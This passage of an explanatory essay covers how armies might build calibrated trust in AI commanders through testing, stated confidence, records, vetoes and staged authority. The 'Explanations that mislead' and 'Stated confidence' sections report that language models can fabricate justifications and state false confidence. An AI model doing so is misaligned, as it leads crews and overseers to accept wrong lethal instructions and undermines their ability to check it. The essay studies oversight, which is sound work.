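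The AI researcher John McCarthy replied in a draft note, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but it doesn't address Parnas's main argument, which was about missing information.

The panel Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, gave a more useful reply. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software was feasible within several years if designers planned the whole defence around keeping the software simple. It agreed with Parnas that no full-scale test was possible short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. If one missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how a large force would do, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's. A defence could offer similar assurance if its parts worked fairly independently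 and testers could check each one separately.

The panel thought that giving up tight coordination would reduce performance only slightly. It estimated that coordinating to cover every target and avoid shooting at the same one twice improved performance by only about 20%.

The city's defence shows what the bargain might look like. Suppose the twelve batteries split into two halves of six. Each half has its own coordinator and shoots only at missiles heading for its side of the city, and each of the twelve missiles is equally likely to head for either side. On average, 1.4 missiles find no interceptor left on their side, and a fifth of the other 10.6 survive their shot:

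1.4 + 10.6 × 0.2 ≈ 3.5

A single coordinator would let through 2.4 missiles per raid on average. Using two smaller systems would let through about one more, but the city could test each system separately, and if one broke down, the other would keep working. The two would need different software, or at least different ways of recognising decoys, because otherwise one trick could still defeat both.

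In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, took a view closer to Parnas's. It judged that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first time the shield was used in a real war, and defined such a failure as a loss of at least 90% of performance. It noted that large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many changes. Officials running the programme replied that the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis had also entered service without complete system tests.

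The dispute was never settled, because the United States never built the shield. How closely an AI commander fits the situation Parnas described depends on its job. A city that uses one to defend against nightly raids can learn from use, as the telephone companies did. If the city survives the AI's first mistakes, engineers can correct the software the next morning. An AI that advises on whether to bomb launch sites on enemy soil is a much closer fit. A government might face that choice once in a war, so it could never collect 300 real trials and might get no chance to correct a serious error.

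CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published guidance called *AI for Military Decision Making* in 2025. It distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as a missile's path, from predictions about what people will do, for which nobody has accurate models. Justified trust will be much easier to build in the first kind.

### Training with the system

Crews who have used an AI for weeks ought to know how it behaves better than crews who have only read the manual. There is little evidence on how well such experience builds trust among soldiers. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, found that few US military research programmes directly studied trust between people and machines. Most tried to build trust into the technology by making it more reliable or easier to understand. The three researchers thought this necessary but not sufficient, and called for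 more experiments under operational conditions and with allied countries.

The US Army has since started on this. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes data from 114 soldiers at six events, including mock battles and live-fire trials with armed drones and a four-legged robot. At several events, soldiers filled in a trust questionnaire before training, after training and after using the machines. In one trial, the researchers put soldiers into groups whose drones had different levels of success. Comparing the groups could show whether trust follows performance, as calibration requires.

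The trial ended when all three drones broke, and the team was still analysing its data when it published. When the researchers looked for groups of questions that people answered in similar ways, some positive questions about trust came out with the wrong sign, so they concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly. The project shows how to study soldiers' trust in realistic conditions, but it doesn't yet show that training improves it.

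Training also has to include the AI's mistakes. If an AI makes a serious error in 1% of its instructions, a crew who train on 50 instructions have about a 60% chance of never seeing one. They may end up trusting the system more than is justified. Instructors can add errors deliberately, but they should tell the crew afterwards how common such errors really are, or the crew may learn to refuse good instructions.

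### Stated confidence

An AI could attach a probability of being right to each instruction, and the crew could obey only those above a threshold. The benefit can be very large. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and the crew loses 10 points for obeying a wrong instruction and 1 point for refusing a right one. The threshold for obeying is then about 91%, so without these probabilities the crew should refuse everything. In 100 instructions, they would refuse 90 right ones and lose 90 points.

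Now suppose the AI can tell its good instructions from its doubtful ones. It marks 80 as 99% likely to be right and 20 as 54% likely, which still averages 90%. The crew obey the first group and refuse the second:

- Obeying the 80 costs 80 × 0.01 × 10 = 8
- Refusing the 20 costs 20 × 0.54 × 1 = 10.8

The total falls from 90 to about 19, although the AI hasn't become any more accurate.

This works only if the stated figures are accurate. If the instructions marked 99% were right only 90% of the time, obeying them would lead to a loss of 80 instead of 8, and the crew would do better to refuse everything. CSET warns that language models can present wrong information confidently, so a number that a model writes beside its answer isn't enough. Testers can check whether about 99 in 100 of the instructions marked 99% turned out right. They have to keep checking, because figures that were accurate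 for last month's raids may be far too high when the enemy changes tactics.

### Explanations that mislead

The reasons an AI gives can increase people's trust in a wrong instruction as easily as in a right one. CSET reports that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. War on the Rocks adds that this problem may get worse as models improve, because weak assumptions can be harder to spot in a more coherent plan.

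An explanation helps if the crew can check it. They can use a second radar to check the claim "This is a decoy because it is slowing down too quickly," but they have no way to check "This matches the pattern of earlier decoys," however reasonable it sounds. A useful explanation would therefore name the observation that would prove it wrong.

Konaev and colleagues also describe a soldier driving in a convoy of partly unmanned trucks who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. The crews around the city could ask similar questions before a raid, such as what the AI would do if it lost contact with three batteries. Engineers could then simulate that loss and check whether the AI's behavior matched its answer, which is much easier than testing an explanation given afterwards.

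### Independent testing

A company that sells an AI commander has an interest in a good test result. At the Nellis trial, the company with the winning tool had also prepared the data for it. *R-BED* grades evidence by how far the testers are from the people who build or operate the system, starting with a team that assesses its own work, followed by a separate team that reports to the same managers. The framework adds that independence doesn't make evidence correct, and a distant evaluator may not understand air defence well enough to find the important failures.

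In a coalition, the evaluators could come from several countries and include the ally with the most to lose. If the harbour district's ally could design its own attacks and run them against the software, the results would be better evidence about favouritism than any assurance from the host government. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* also recommends that senior decision-makers take part in testing the systems they will rely on. A general who has watched the software fail in an exercise will probably ask better questions about it than one who has only read its test score.

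Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that ranks courses of action. An army could therefore thoroughly test a missile but barely test the planning software that chooses its target.

Evaluators also need to test each task separately, because AI abilities are uneven. Nichols cites results from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes people 30 hours, but it failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A person who can do the first job can normally do the second, and officers rely on that kind of inference when they judge subordinates. But an AI's brilliant defence against ballistic missiles would be weak evidence that it can track which batteries have reloaded.

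### Records for review

CSET recommends that each unit appoint a responsible AI officer to record both the system's faults and its users' mistakes. Armed forces already have similar officers and reports for accidents. For an AI commander, a useful record would include the software version, the data it used, the instruction it sent, its confidence level and what the crew did.

Such records have worked well for older systems. Investigators used the tapes from the USS Vincennes to show that the airliner was climbing, though the crew remembered it descending. In the missile raid, a record could show whether a missile got through because the AI mislabelled it, the instruction arrived late, or a crew refused to fire. Engineers would then know what to fix, and the crews would know which program to doubt.

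Records of each raid would also provide evidence for the next one. But they help only if somebody reads them and is free to report what they show. An officer whose promotion depends on the AI programme's success is a poor choice to review them.

### After a mistake

Suppose an AI has sent 300 correct instructions and then sends a disastrous one. If the error was random, the evidence has changed only a little, even though the crews may feel that they can never rely on the AI again. With the same starting assumption as before, the estimated error rate rises from 1/302 (about 0.33%) to 2/303 (about 0.66%). A crew that could tolerate an error rate of 9% should carry on.

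The error might instead reveal a weakness that affects a whole class of instructions. Suppose the AI mistakes any jet that flies low over the river for a drone. Its overall error rate may still be under 1%, but its instructions about low objects near the river could be worthless. Trust repair therefore has to start with finding the cause:

1. The commander suspends the affected kind of instruction and leaves the rest in force.
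2. Engineers replay the night's data, changing one detail at a time until they find what caused the error.
3. The commander tells every crew what went wrong, which instructions it affected and which it did not.
4. Engineers correct the fault and test the new version on fresh cases as well as the one that failed.
5. The commander restores the suspended instructions after a number of clean trials that he or she fixed beforehand.

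An apology from the AI or a reassuring briefing could restore confidence much faster, but the jets over the river would be in just as much danger. There is little direct evidence on how long soldiers would take to trust an AI commander again, since no armed force has publicly put one in charge of human units. The case for telling crews the cause comes from the earlier experiments, in which people blamed the wrong program after a loss, but pilots who could see which drone was faulty kept trusting the others.

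### Why RUSI thinks human control isn't enough

Governments usually promise "meaningful human control" when people worry about military AI. RUSI argued in 2022 that this was no longer an adequate answer. Its authors, Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill, pointed out that more oversight of the technology does not prevent people from misusing it, even by accident. In their account, a commander has to be able to trust five things:

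- the purpose for which the armed force is using the AI
- the data that go into it
- the process by which it reaches a result
- the result itself
- the organisation around it, including its training, careers and headquarters

Balis and O'Neill consider the last the hardest, and probably the most important. Even when the AI and the veto button both work properly, an officer may fail to use the veto because her superiors reward speed, because she has never practised without the software, or because the last officer who overruled the AI lost his job.

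Their argument shows that human control requires more than a person beside the machine, not that it is useless. How much more depends on what that person has to decide and when.

### Human intent and AI execution

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose in *Meaningful Human Command* that command replace "meaningful human control", which they think assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who supervises every step. People would state their intent, set how much risk an AI-enabled force may take and define its limits, as superiors do for human subordinates under mission command. The machines would then decide how to carry out that intent.

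The obedience threshold defines acceptable risk precisely. If a commander decides that shooting down an allied jet is ten times as bad as letting a missile through, the AI should not order a shot unless it is at least 91% sure the target is a missile. Setting this threshold is an act of command that shapes thousands of decisions no person could make individually.

Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines fit mission command only partly, and they answer "yes and no" for several of its principles. One is mutual trust, which runs in both directions between a human commander and subordinates. They illustrate the idea with a fictional case instead of an experiment, so it isn't yet clear how often an AI would correctly understand a commander's intent. One simple test would be to give the same intent to the AI and to ten experienced officers, and see where their plans differ.

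### Approving actions in advance

A commander can also approve a limited set of actions before a raid. CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and circumstances in which their forces may use decision-support software. An order for the city's defense might let the AI direct fire from dusk to dawn at fast objects approaching from the north. The AI could use at most eight interceptors an hour and could not target anything inside the corridor for friendly aircraft.

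Setting the AI's limits in advance suits missile defence well. People can think the limits through while they have time, and a lawyer or an ally can read them before anything happens. Ships have used preset rules for decades. But an enemy who learns the limits will attack outside them, perhaps by sending missiles along the friendly corridor. The order must therefore state what happens when an attack falls outside the limits. The arrangement will fail when it is most needed if the AI stops and hands the problem to an officer who has ten seconds to act and doesn't know what is happening in the battle.

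### A veto with enough time to use it

Military Strategy Magazine describes a fictional NATO officer who has 30 seconds to authorise a proposal from an AI that has been right all week. She suspects a trap, and a mistake could start a world war. She formally has a veto, but she can't check her suspicion in 30 seconds.

Suppose the AI sends 40 instructions in a four-minute raid, and an officer has to approve them all. She has an average of six seconds for each. If a proper check takes 40 seconds, she can check only six and has to approve the other 34 without properly checking them.

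She could instead approve only the few instructions where a mistake would be worst, such as shots near the friendly corridor, and leave the others to rules set in advance. Designers also have to decide what happens if she doesn't answer in time. The obedience threshold suggests holding fire when a wrong shot would be much worse than a missed one, and firing when the reverse is true.

A human commander's power to veto an AI's plan is more useful when she has time to study it, as she might if she had a day to review next week's plan. Even then, she needs superiors who won't punish her for a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong.

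### Widening authority in stages

Armed forces could expand an AI's authority in stages. The AI could first make recommendations during real raids without showing them to the people running the defence, and reviewers could compare its recommendations with those people's decisions. If it does well, it could assign targets with an officer's approval, then without approval within narrow limits. Army Cyber Command already gives its network agents more freedom as they perform well.

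The earlier figures suggest how long each stage might last. If a wrong instruction is ten times as bad as a refusal, about 32 clean, independent trials might be enough. If it is a thousand times as bad, the AI would need about 3,000, and might never earn that authority. Nichols wants commanders to qualify AI agents on real missions, task by task, and to take responsibility for the risk. His experience comes from directing dozens of agents at home as a hobby, mostly to find cheap computer hardware. It shows that agents can follow a broad aim, but not that they can do so in combat.

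CSET adds that operators involved in lethal decisions should pass an examination and that units should renew their certification regularly. The AI's authority should also be easy to reduce. If commanders only ever expand it, a run of easy operations will eventually lead them to give the AI powers that were never tested in difficult ones.

| Way of dividing authority | What people decide | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
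| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human intent, AI execution | The aim, the acceptable risk and the limits | Operations that change too fast for detailed orders | The AI may fill gaps in the aim badly |
| Advance approval | Which actions the AI may take, where and when | Missile raids | The enemy can attack outside the limits |
| Veto with enough time | Whether an important instruction goes ahead | Planning, and strikes on enemy soil | People may approve out of habit |
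| Authority in stages | When the evidence justifies more or less freedom | Any new system | Success at one task may not carry over to the next |

A city could use all four together. Ministers might set the aim, a commander might approve each night's limits, an officer might keep a veto over shots near friendly aircraft, and reviewers might decide each month whether to change the limits.

### A trial headquarters

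War on the Rocks proposes that the Pentagon choose one headquarters as a testbed for different ways of organising a staff around AI. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* examines three models of an AI-enabled staff and argues that today's staff system, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too slow. RUSI also calls for more experiments with other forms of command.

Such a trial could answer questions that the Nellis event left open. The Nellis event used tidy data and measured whether the software's plans were workable. A trial headquarters could work from incomplete and contradictory reports, against an opposing team that knows how the software works and tries to fool it. The trial could give the same problem to a traditional staff, a smaller staff using AI, and that smaller staff after its network fails.

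The organisers should count two kinds of mistake: good plans that the staff rejected and bad plans that it followed. To measure the second, they would have to plant errors in some of the AI's plans, and they would need many such errors. If one staff caught 14 of 20 and another caught 10, the difference could easily be luck. A two-week event would probably be too short to collect enough cases or to show how vigilant a staff remains after the software has been right for months.
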